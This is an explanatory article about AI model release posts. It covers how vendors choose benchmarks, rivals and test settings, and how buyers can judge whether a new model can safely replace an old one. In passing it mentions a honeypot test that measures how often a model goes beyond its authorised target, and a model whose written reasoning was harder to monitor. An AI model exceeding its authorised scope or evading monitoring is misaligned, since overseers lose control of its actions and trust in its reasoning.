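# Benchmark Gains and Real-World Performance in New AI Model Releases: How Vendors Report Comparisons and How to Judge a Replacement

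## What a model release claims and what replacing a model requires

In a model release, an AI company offers an updated language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publishes evidence that the new version improves on earlier ones. Releases are now frequent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and had added GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by mid-November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and has since released Claude Fable 5.2. A firm that uses one of these models to sort its mail or write its code therefore has to decide several times a year whether to switch to a new one.

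According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, the gap between the top models is also shrinking, and companies now compete more on cost, reliability and usefulness in real work. These qualities are not easy to judge from a table of test scores.

### What a vendor publishes

The main document in a model release is the release post, the web page on which the vendor (the company selling the model) announces it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is a typical example. OpenAI opens it by calling the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned", then covers computer use, office work, coding, science and cybersecurity, with a few headline results for each. Statements from customers who had early access appear between these sections. The head of applied research at Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, describes "a significant quality improvement" over GPT-5.6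 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. A comparison table follows the price. It has about forty rows, one per test, with the new model in the first column and the earlier model and competitors beside it. Many of the competitors' cells are blank. Footnotes give the conditions of particular tests.

Vendors also publish a system card, a longer document with test methods, safety results and caveats. A caveat may get one paragraph in the post and a full explanation in the card. For instance, OpenAI mentions in the Astra post that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in its tests, and gives the detailed findings in the card.

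Developers read a release announcement for the price and the name their software uses to call the model, managers look for customers like themselves, and journalists need a headline. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) took its title from the company's own slogan (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). A week later OpenAI published a second announcement of the same model for business buyers, *GPT‑6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*. Anthropic's September release combined lower costs for some users, adjusted safety measures and new privacy safeguards for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this combination could become the new standard approach.

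### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and the score is the share that the model answers correctly. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.6%. The choice of scoring rule can decide which model comes out ahead. For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives each model two scores, one from a marking rubric and one an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head contests, as in chess. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, by 66.1 to 61.2 on the rubric but loses by 1785 to 1800 on Elo.

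In both tests and products, a model usually runs inside a harness, which is software that gives it instructions and tools such as a web browser, stores notes and retries failed steps. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, is an example. OpenAI sped up computer use in Codex when it launched Astra, and the 1.9-fold speed gain it reported on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, comes from the new model and the new harness together. A customer who runs Astra in a different harness shouldn't expect the full gain.

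The effort level sets how much a model reasons before it answers, which changes its score, response time and cost. GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from low to max. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gave its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, his usual test for new models, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at max.

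Those bills are based on tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Vendors usually set prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes, including its reasoning). The developers' page for the model, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 4.5 cents. If the model first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the same request costs 19.5 cents.

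A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model that software can request by name. Anthropic offered one as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 29, 2025. Snapshots are meant to keep a model's behaviour the same until the customer decides to change it. An undated name gives less assurance of this. For example, gpt-5.6 is an alias that OpenAI routes to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the only snapshot OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra is the undated gpt-6-astra.

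Last, when a safeguard blocks a request, a fallback sends it to another, usually weaker, model. For example, when the cybersecurity safeguard flags a question to Claude Fable 5.2 in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

### One model, two ways in

The same model can behave differently in a chat product than through an application programming interface (API). In a chat product such as ChatGPT or the Claude app, the vendor writes the standing instructions (the system prompt) and chooses the tools. Through the API, a customer's own software sends requests to the model, and the customer has to supply the instructions and tools. OpenAI notes beneath its Astra table that it ran the tests in its research environment or through the API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its prompts and tools differ.

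Most of Anthropic's apps automatically switch to a fallback model when a question to Fable 5.2 is flagged, but API customers have to configure the switch themselves. A pharmacist who asks the Claude app a flagged biology question therefore gets an answer from Claude Opus 5, while a hospital whose own software sends the same question gets a refusal if nobody has set up the fallback. Both would say they were using Fable 5.2, but they might have very different opinions of it.

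### Four claims in one announcement

A release post tends to run together four claims:

1. The new model scores higher on the tests that the vendor chose to print.
2. It is more capable in general.
3. It is better for a given user's work.
4. The user can put it in the earlier model's place without breaking anything.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Higher benchmark scores, for example, don't establish greater general capability. The Astra post reports some very large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, including from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific research tasks. But in the same table, the two models are almost level on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, at 61.2 and 60.9. Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead of both at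 65.7. Willison quoted the firm's launch-day comment, which put Astra two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate coding index.

OpenAI has a reasonable reply. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that Astra achieved stronger results in several evaluations with far fewer output tokens and at a lower estimated cost per task. A capability index doesn't measure token use or cost. The index also depends on which tests its creators chose, so a tie on it doesn't prove that two models are equally able. But "most intelligent in the world" is a claim about general capability, and the benchmarks where Astra leads can't establish it.

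Vendors distinguish a model's general capability from its fitness for a particular user's work, though seldom in the headline. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 on all but one of the scores that Anthropic publishes for both, yet Anthropic advises customers to start with Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token, for most everyday coding and office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* similarly recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. A model can also do well on tests and still annoy the people who use it. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers of Astra complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon.

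A hypothetical insurer receives a thousand claim letters a month. Model A extracts the policy number, date and amount from each letter, and the insurer's own program files the result. The vendor then releases model B.

If B's release post reports large gains in mathematics and coding, but A and B score about the same on every other kind of test, then B scores higher on the chosen tests without being more capable in general. Even if B were stronger in every field, the insurer might gain nothing. A may already read every legible letter correctly and fail only where the scanner cut off the policy number, which a more capable model couldn't recover either.

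Suppose, finally, that B is in fact better for this insurer's work, getting 960 letters right out of a thousand where A gets 940. But A always wrote dates as 2026-03-04, and B writes them as "March 4, 2026". The filing program accepts only A's format, so it rejects every letter on the first morning.

### An average gain and a safe substitution

The date problem is a nuisance that a programmer can fix in an afternoon. The 20 extra letters hide something worse, because 20 is a net figure. B corrects some of A's 60 mistakes and makes new mistakes on letters that A handled properly. A new mistake of that sort is a regression: a task that the earlier model did correctly and the new one does not. If *f* is the number of mistakes that B fixes and *r* the number of regressions, then

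*f* − *r* = 960 − 940 = 20.

A made only 60 mistakes, so *f* can be at most 60, and *r* can be anything from 0 to 40. The two totals are the same in all of these cases, and a release table contains only totals.

Suppose that each month B correctly handles 45 letters that A got wrong, but makes mistakes on 25 that A got right. The insurer's clerks already knew which letters gave A trouble and checked them by hand, so each fix saves about $5 of their time, or $225 a month. Nobody checks the 25 letters B gets wrong, because A handled them correctly, and each mistake leads to a wrong payment that costs $40 to correct, or $1,000 a month. The more accurate model therefore leaves the insurer $775 a month worse off, at least until the clerks learn where the new mistakes are. With different costs B could save money, but the insurer can't know until it has compared the two models letter by letter.

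People build habits around a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Whether a new model can safely replace an old one therefore depends on everything people have built around the old one, which an average gain doesn't measure.

### What a replacement has to preserve

A replacement therefore has to do what the earlier model did well, at an acceptable cost and speed, and in the form that existing prompts and software expect. Vendors' own instructions for switching are good evidence that this doesn't happen automatically. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 as "mostly drop-in" but lists four changes that can break a customer's code. One is that Fable 5.2 returns an error when software alters earlier parts of a conversation and then sends the model's old reasoning back with it.

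Other changes cause no errors and show up only in the results, the waiting time and the invoice. Some customers kept Fable 5.1's answers quick with a line in the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating." In Anthropic's testing, that line didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Reasoning counts toward the length limit that the customer sets for a response, so a request with a tight limit can now reach it before the model starts its answer. For customers moving from Opus 5.5, software that doesn't specify an effort level will run at high effort instead of medium, and each token costs twice as much.

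Even an improvement can cause problems. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its predecessors, but warns in *Using GPT-6* that it is also more sensitive to the instruction files that many teams keep in their projects. Unclear or conflicting guidance in one of these files may make it pause and delay the work. Astra is also more likely to ask the user a question where earlier models would have made an assumption, which is useful when someone is there to answer but a problem in an unattended overnight job. OpenAI recommends changing the prompts and supplies sample wording, but the customer has to notice the problem first.

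A new model can therefore be worth adopting even if it doesn't score higher. OpenAI markets GPT-6.1 Sol as offering nearly Astra's performance at a lower cost. Someone who wants to spend less may choose it if the loss in performance stays within a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they decided beforehand to accept. Someone whose current model fails at an important task needs a real gain on that task and may pay more for it.

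A user deciding whether to replace a model can start with the quickest checks. The first is to read the release table to see which tests the vendor chose and which models it compared with the new one. The next is to find out how each score was produced, including the effort level and harness, and then whether the tests resemble the user's own work. Vendors' studies, customers' statements and other users' opinions can add information, though each has its own bias. Running both models on the user's own tasks is worthwhile only after these checks, and working out the cost and making the switch come last. The early checks take about an hour and often settle the matter. If a new model costs more and its vendor shows no gain on anything close to the user's work, there is little reason to test it.

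## How release tables choose benchmarks, rivals and earlier models

A release table can mislead even when every number in it is correct, because the vendor chooses which tests and models to include and which results to put at the top of the page. The table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a useful example because it is long and has detailed footnotes. It has 40 rows and six columns, one each for Astra, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic (Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

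### How much Astra gained over GPT-5.6 Sol

Six rows cover safety, where a lower score is usually better. Another row, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields), has no score for Sol. On the remaining 33 rows, Astra outscores Sol by 0.3 to 92.1 points, with every score put on a 100-point scale. The median gain is 6.9 points, but a few very large gains raise the mean to 15.1. Astra gained less than 3 points on 11 of these rows and more than 20 on 10.

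OpenAI put five tests from the upper part of that range at the top of the post: Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. Astra's smallest gain on these is 14.6 points, about twice the median for the whole table. Its largest is 92.1 points on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test for which OpenAI also changed two settings. Charts for all 40 tests would be too many to read, and it's unsurprising that a company would highlight its best results. But someone who reads only the top of the post will expect a much bigger jump than most of the rows support.

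Here are eight of the rows, from the largest gain to the smallest:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 54% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 33% |
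| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 86% |
| Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work) | 53.6% | 59.3% | 5.7 | 12% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | 26% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 | 1% |

The last column is the gain divided by the points Sol missed, or (new − old) / (100 − old). This adjusts for how little room a high-scoring model has to improve. GPQA Diamond and DeepSWE both show a gain of 1.4 points, but on GPQA that is a quarter of the points Sol missed. A vendor can choose whichever description sounds best. On AutomationBench, for example, it could accurately say that the score "more than doubled" or that Astra "recovered 28% of the missing points", though Astra still misses 58.6 points out of 100.

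Small gains are easier to judge as numbers of tasks. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so one task is worth about 0.9 points and a gain of 1.4 points is fewer than two tasks. Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same row, 74.1% to 73.8%, is about a third of a task. Astra's score is presumably an average over several runs, since 74.1% of 113 tasks is 83.7. A team that uses Sol for similar software engineering has almost no reason to switch based on this row, and a biology group has even less reason based on the LifeSciBench row.

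### Tests that disappear, and tests that change

Vendors often drop a test from one release to the next. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, R&D World (2026) compiled a comparison that included SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which test whether a model can fix problems in existing software. It also included Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can use a computer through its screen. OpenAI's September table omits both SWE-bench tests and has newer versions of the other two.

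Vendors usually replace a benchmark because scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves little room to measure improvement. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all scored between 82.7% and 88.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 scores only 44.5%, and the six models in OpenAI's table range from 19.1% to 57.9%, so a buyer learns far more from the newer version. OpenAI's Astra post highlights scores of 97.6%, 99.9% and 100% on three tests, which will be of little use at the next release for the same reason.

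Saturation is a weaker explanation for the absence of SWE-bench Pro. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, so there was room for improvement, especially for OpenAI. OpenAI's post gives no reason for leaving it out. There may be a good one, but anyone who had followed the test in June couldn't tell in September whether OpenAI had closed the 21-point gap.

New versions of a test cause a different problem, because the scale changes while the name stays nearly the same. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 67.0 for Astra on version 1.4 of Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index. Astra hadn't become worse by November, but OpenAI was then using version 2.1, on which the model scores 53, according to 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a critical article on a Chinese news portal.

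Comparing Agents' Last Exam scores from different releases can mislead even a careful reader. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra, the November model, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网 gives the new model's score as 78.3%, so the older one must have scored 73.1%. But OpenAI had published a score of 59.3% for the older model in September, so the tasks, scoring or settings must have changed. Subtracting the September figure from the November one would give a gain of 19 points, nearly four times what OpenAI reported.

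### The vendor's own tests

OpenAI labels eight of the 40 rows "internal", so outsiders generally can't inspect the tasks or rerun them. Four of the eight have no score for any rival. The number of in-house tests is higher than eight. ExploitBench (June–August 2026) tests a model's ability to turn recent software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI describes it as an internal evaluation in the post, but its row has no such label. OpenAI also built the ExploitGym honeypot test, which measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised target.

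Private tests have an advantage because public tasks can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then partly reflect memory. OpenAI says it built the new ExploitBench because of this worry, using flaws from the preceding three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, compared with 100% on the original, though some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

That row also shows why footnotes matter. It gives Sol 5.5%, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that this figure is an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using the 11.5% figure reduces the gain from 33.5 points to 27.5, though Astra is clearly better either way. OpenAI disclosed the problem, but it put the older model's lower score in the table.

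### Which rivals get a column, and which cells stay blank

The Astra table has no column for Meta. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the same day, shows Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 about level with Astra on the Coding Agent Index, with each model running in its own company's coding tool. Google has a column, but Gemini 3.8 Flash has scores in only eight of the 40 rows.

Of the table's 240 cells, 91 are blank. Astra has a score on every row and Sol lacks only two, so the other 89 blanks belong to the rivals, and more than half of the rivals' cells are empty. Fable 5.1, which led Astra on the Intelligence Index by more than four points, lacks 23 scores. On 13 rows no rival has a score at all, so Astra has nobody to lose to except Sol. (On one of those, a test built around impossible tasks, even Sol has no score.)

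Only seven rows have a score for all six models. Astra leads on four of them, Fable 5 on two and Fable 5.1 on one, so Astra is less dominant in these rows than a quick scan of the whole table suggests. Seven rows are too few to rank the models, especially as some of the margins are tiny.

Vendors have several legitimate reasons to leave a cell blank. One is that a rival's model refuses the test. OpenAI says in a footnote that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 refuse most of the questions in LifeSciBench and two other biology and chemistry benchmarks. A score that mostly counted refusals would be a poor measure of ability. Refusals explain the six blank cells for those two models, but not the six on the same three rows for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

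Timing is another reason for missing scores. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra, and six rows of OpenAI's table give a score for Fable 5 but not for Fable 5.1. One of them is the Coding Agent Index, on which Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 70, the highest of any model and three points above Astra. OpenAI may well have finished its table before that score was available, but a reader a day later can quickly look it up.

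Testing rivals can also be expensive. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, one task on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 costs an average of $44.70 when the later Fable 5.2 runs at its highest effort level. A number copied from a rival's announcement may come from a modified test, so leaving a blank can be better than printing a bad comparison. In the Astra table, for example, OpenAI adds a footnote to Claude's BenchCAD scores about three modifications to the test.

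Still, OpenAI could fill blank cells by running rival models itself when it chose to, as it did with all the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. Where Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used Opus 5 as a fallback. Many other cells, including nearly all of Gemini's, are blank without explanation. These blanks aren't evidence that Astra would lose those rows, but the table can't show that it is the best model there.

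The missing score a buyer might most want is the one for OpenAI's own Sol on Humanity's Last Exam. Without it, readers can't tell whether Astra improved on Sol, its predecessor. Astra scores 57.2% with tools, well behind all three Claude models, which score between 63.6% and 65.0%. R&D World lists 52.2% for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, so OpenAI has made some progress since then if the two test set-ups are comparable.

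### "The best model for software engineering"

In the same post, OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". The coding part of the table has six rows. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, on DeepSWE and on an internal test of database migration, which is the work of moving stored data to a new system. On the other three a Claude model is ahead:

| Coding row | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
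|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% | 63.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% | 53.4% |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 68.1 |

The differences are small enough that the models could fairly be called level, which would contradict the post's unhedged claim that one is the best. Lee found a similar result in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Astra led overall with 166, followed by Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162, and its mathematics score of 170 was a record. On software engineering, it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

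OpenAI's best defence is cost. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5 on the Coding Agent Index at less than half the cost per task, which would have been a better claim to put in the post. Many engineering teams would reasonably prefer the cheaper of two models with the same score.

OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing results unfavorable to its own model. Astra trails at least one rival on five rows of the table: the three coding rows above, Humanity's Last Exam and the Intelligence Index. On the last two, it trails all three Claude models. OpenAI could have cut these rows, and few readers would have noticed. Readers can check the software engineering claim mostly from OpenAI's own numbers.

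### Which earlier model counts as the starting point

The size of a reported gain depends on which earlier model the vendor compares against. Zeeb (2026), whose employer Vellum sells tools for building AI products, notes in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* that Anthropic's previous release, Fable 5.1, nearly doubled Fable 5's result on business workflows. OpenAI's table lists the scores on that benchmark, AutomationBench, as 17.4% for Fable 5 and 31.4% for Fable 5.1, a gain of 14 points. But Opus 5 already scored 26.9%, so a customer moving from Opus 5 would gain 4.5 points, about a third as much.

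Zeeb also found Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5 in every category that Anthropic published. Among the rows OpenAI chose two days later, Fable 5.1 trails Opus 5 on three: DeepSWE (67.4% to 73.7%), FrontierCode 1.1 Main (50.9% to 53.4%) and, narrowly, the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Test settings may explain part of this. Even so, the companies' choices of rows were enough to give a customer with Opus 5 quite different impressions of the upgrade.

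Some tables include no rivals. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a few weeks after strong releases from Google and Anthropic, it compared the model in its post only with its own GPT-5.1. That didn't help buyers choose between companies, but it was the comparison that existing GPT-5.1 users needed, and the same team had run both models.

### Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic makes many of the same choices as OpenAI, including printing results on which its new models trail. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, has a much shorter table that compares the new models with Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table covers 14 benchmarks on 15 lines because the office-work test AA-Briefcase has two scores. By Franzen's count, one of the two new Claude models leads on 13 of the 15 lines. Gemini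 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%, and Opus 5.5 has the highest Elo rating on AA-Briefcase.

*Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that seven of the rows have a dash for Astra or Carbon, so some of the 13 leads are over an incomplete set of rivals. Anthropic has a good excuse for any missing Carbon scores, because Google had announced the model on October 28, given it first to selected cybersecurity defenders, and still had it in limited release when Fable 5.2 came out. Astra had been on sale for two months, so any dash in its column needs another explanation.

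On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, Astra 42.8% and Carbon 41.1%. But Fable ran at Xhigh effort and Carbon at Medium. At High effort Fable scored 45.3%, still ahead of Carbon's listed score, and the table doesn't show what Carbon would have scored with more effort. On some cybersecurity and biology rows, the figure in Fable's column belongs to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Franzen adds that the laboratories used different tasks for another security test, CyScenarioBench, as Anthropic acknowledges in its system card, so two scores on the same row may not come from the same test.

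A shorter table also leaves out more results. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 also beat Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, another test of office work in which a judge compares finished documents. The launch table omits that result, though it would be useful to someone who wants a model to write reports. Mowshowitz still thinks Fable 5.2 is a real advance because of its large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs. Vonk reports that the model's score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%.

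### Nine missing tasks in the GPT-6.2 Astra comparison

OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. Its main comparison with Anthropic's model was on Agents' Last Exam, where OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI also noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks where a fallback model stepped in. 凤凰网 treats this as a trick hidden in small print.

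It's possible to work out how much the nine tasks could matter. Fable 5.2 scored 72.8% on the tasks that counted, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3%. Suppose that the full test has *N* tasks, that Astra's score covers all of them, and that Fable would have earned full marks on all nine missing tasks. Fable's score on the full test would then be

(0.728 × (*N* − 9) + 9) / *N*.

This reaches 78.3% only if *N* is 44 or less, so on any longer test Astra keeps its lead even if Fable passed all nine. If Fable had failed all nine, Astra's lead would be larger than OpenAI claimed. The exclusion is unlikely to have created Astra's lead.

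Missing tasks can matter more when scores are close. For GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, just above the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported that week for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI had run only 477 of the 500 tasks, because the others didn't work on its systems. Counting the 23 missing tasks as failures, which is the harshest way to count them, lowers GPT-5's score to 71.5% and puts it behind Opus 4.1.

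OpenAI's text on the GPT-6.2 comparison doesn't mention Gemini 4 Carbon, a close rival that appears in its own chart. According to 凤凰网, the chart for Agents' Last Exam shows Carbon at 77.4% for $4.60 per task and Astra at 78.3% for $4.47. Beating Carbon by 0.9 points at about the same cost makes a weaker headline than beating Fable by 5.5 points at a twentieth of the cost.

Even the cost ratio depends on the test. 凤凰网 gives the average cost per task on the Intelligence Index as $4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 for Fable 5.2, so Astra costs 15% as much as Fable, rather than 5%. The saving is still large, but a customer who budgets for 5% could pay three times as much as planned.

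Outside evaluators reported mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it gained five points over GPT-6 Astra on that index, placing second to Fable 5.2. On the firm's Coding Agent Index, according to 凤凰网, the new Astra scored 53, the same as the old one, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell three points to 49. OpenAI also highlighted a record on the Vals Science Index, but Astra came seventh on the overall index from the same evaluation firm, Vals.

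### How charts are drawn

Vendors also choose how to chart their results, and the charts sometimes contain mistakes. During the GPT-5 launch broadcast in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart in which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, while the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% had the same height. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup". The chart in the written announcement was correct. Errors like this are easy to catch because the numbers are printed on the bars.

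A correctly drawn chart can still mislead, so it is always worth checking where the axis begins. On GPQA Diamond, Sol scored 94.6% and Astra scored 96.0%. If the axis starts at zero, Astra's bar is 1.5% taller than Sol's, and most people would see no difference. If the axis starts at 94%, Astra's bar is more than three times as tall.

Recent announcements often plot score against cost per task. The models that matter are those on the Pareto frontier, which no other model beats on both score and cost. This format helps buyers because it shows cheap models that are nearly as good as expensive ones. But a vendor can leave out a model that belongs on the frontier, which makes the others look better.

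### What research has measured about selective reporting

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of tests can affect how well a method appears to rank. The study compared many programs that predict the next values in a series of measurements, using a range of datasets. It then examined how each program would rank if its inventor could choose which four datasets to report, four being the number that most papers in the field use. With the right four, 46% of the programs could be presented as the best and 77% as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

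The research studied forecasting programs, so its exact percentages may not carry over to chatbots, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce in the Astra table. Someone who wanted to argue that Astra is no better than Sol could print only GPQA Diamond, DeepSWE, LifeSciBench and the Intelligence Index, on which the average gain is 0.9 points. On OpenAI's five headline tests, which come from the same table, the average gain is 38.6 points. The research also gives a reason to prefer long tables like OpenAI's to short ones, even though long tables have more blanks.

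Vendors can also choose among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies could test several private versions there and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. That launch became notorious because Meta's arena entry differed from the model it released. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

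This inflates scores because the highest of many results is likely to have benefited from chance. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points above the true value. The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a vendor runs a benchmark at several settings and reports the highest result. OpenAI states that each score in the Astra table is the maximum at any effort level.

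### A short way to read any release table

A reader can go through the following steps in about half an hour, most of it with the vendor's own page open.

1. Before looking at the scores, write down the two or three rows closest to the work in question. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to repeat the vendor's selection.
2. Find the column for the model now in use. If there isn't one, look for both models on an outside index, and don't assume that a gain over some other earlier model applies.
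3. Subtract the old score from the new one on the chosen rows, and find the median gain for the whole table. Where the gain is small, look up the number of tasks and work out how many tasks it represents.
4. Look for blanks on those rows. Footnotes may explain them, and an outside evaluator or the rival's own announcement may supply the missing score. Check that the version number of the test is the same.
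5. Open the vendor's previous release post. For each test that has vanished, check whether the old scores were already close to the maximum. If they weren't, search for a newer result elsewhere.
6. Give little weight to internal tests without rivals' scores when comparing companies. They can still help someone who is moving from one of the vendor's models to another.
7. Read the footnotes for the chosen rows, especially any that mention excluded tasks, modified tests or a different effort level, and note each row where the new model trails.

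## Why one model gets different scores under different test settings

Footnotes matter because a score depends on the test settings as well as the model. Suppose a vendor prints a score for the earlier model A under old settings, *S*(A, old), and a score for the new model B under new settings, *S*(B, new). The gain in the table is then the sum of a model gain and a settings effect:

*S*(B, new) − *S*(A, old) = [*S*(B, old) − *S*(A, old)] + [*S*(B, new) − *S*(B, old)]

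The model gain, *S*(B, old) − *S*(A, old), is what a customer pays for when switching. The customer can sometimes get the settings effect for free by changing the same settings on A. Readers can't separate the model gain from the settings effect in a table that gives only two scores.

### Effort level

Customers can change the effort level themselves. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra at all five levels on the current version of its Intelligence Index:

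| Effort level | Score | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |

The same model scores 14 points higher at the max setting than at low, and nine of those points come from moving from low to medium. Moving from xhigh to max adds two points and doubles the time. Medium is the default, so customers who never change the setting get a score of 52 rather than the 57 they read about.

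Those five points are as large as the gain that Artificial Analysis found between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so someone who moves from the old model at its max setting to the new one at its default may notice no improvement.

The effort setting can also change which company is ahead. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index only at max effort. At xhigh, it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62.

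OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra table reports the highest score at any effort level for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a reasonable way to show what a model can do at its best. But the best score on one row may come from the max setting and the best on another from high, so there may be no single setting that reproduces the whole column for a customer. The rule also favours the model that gains more from extra reasoning, even if most of its customers will never pay for it.

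### Harness and tools

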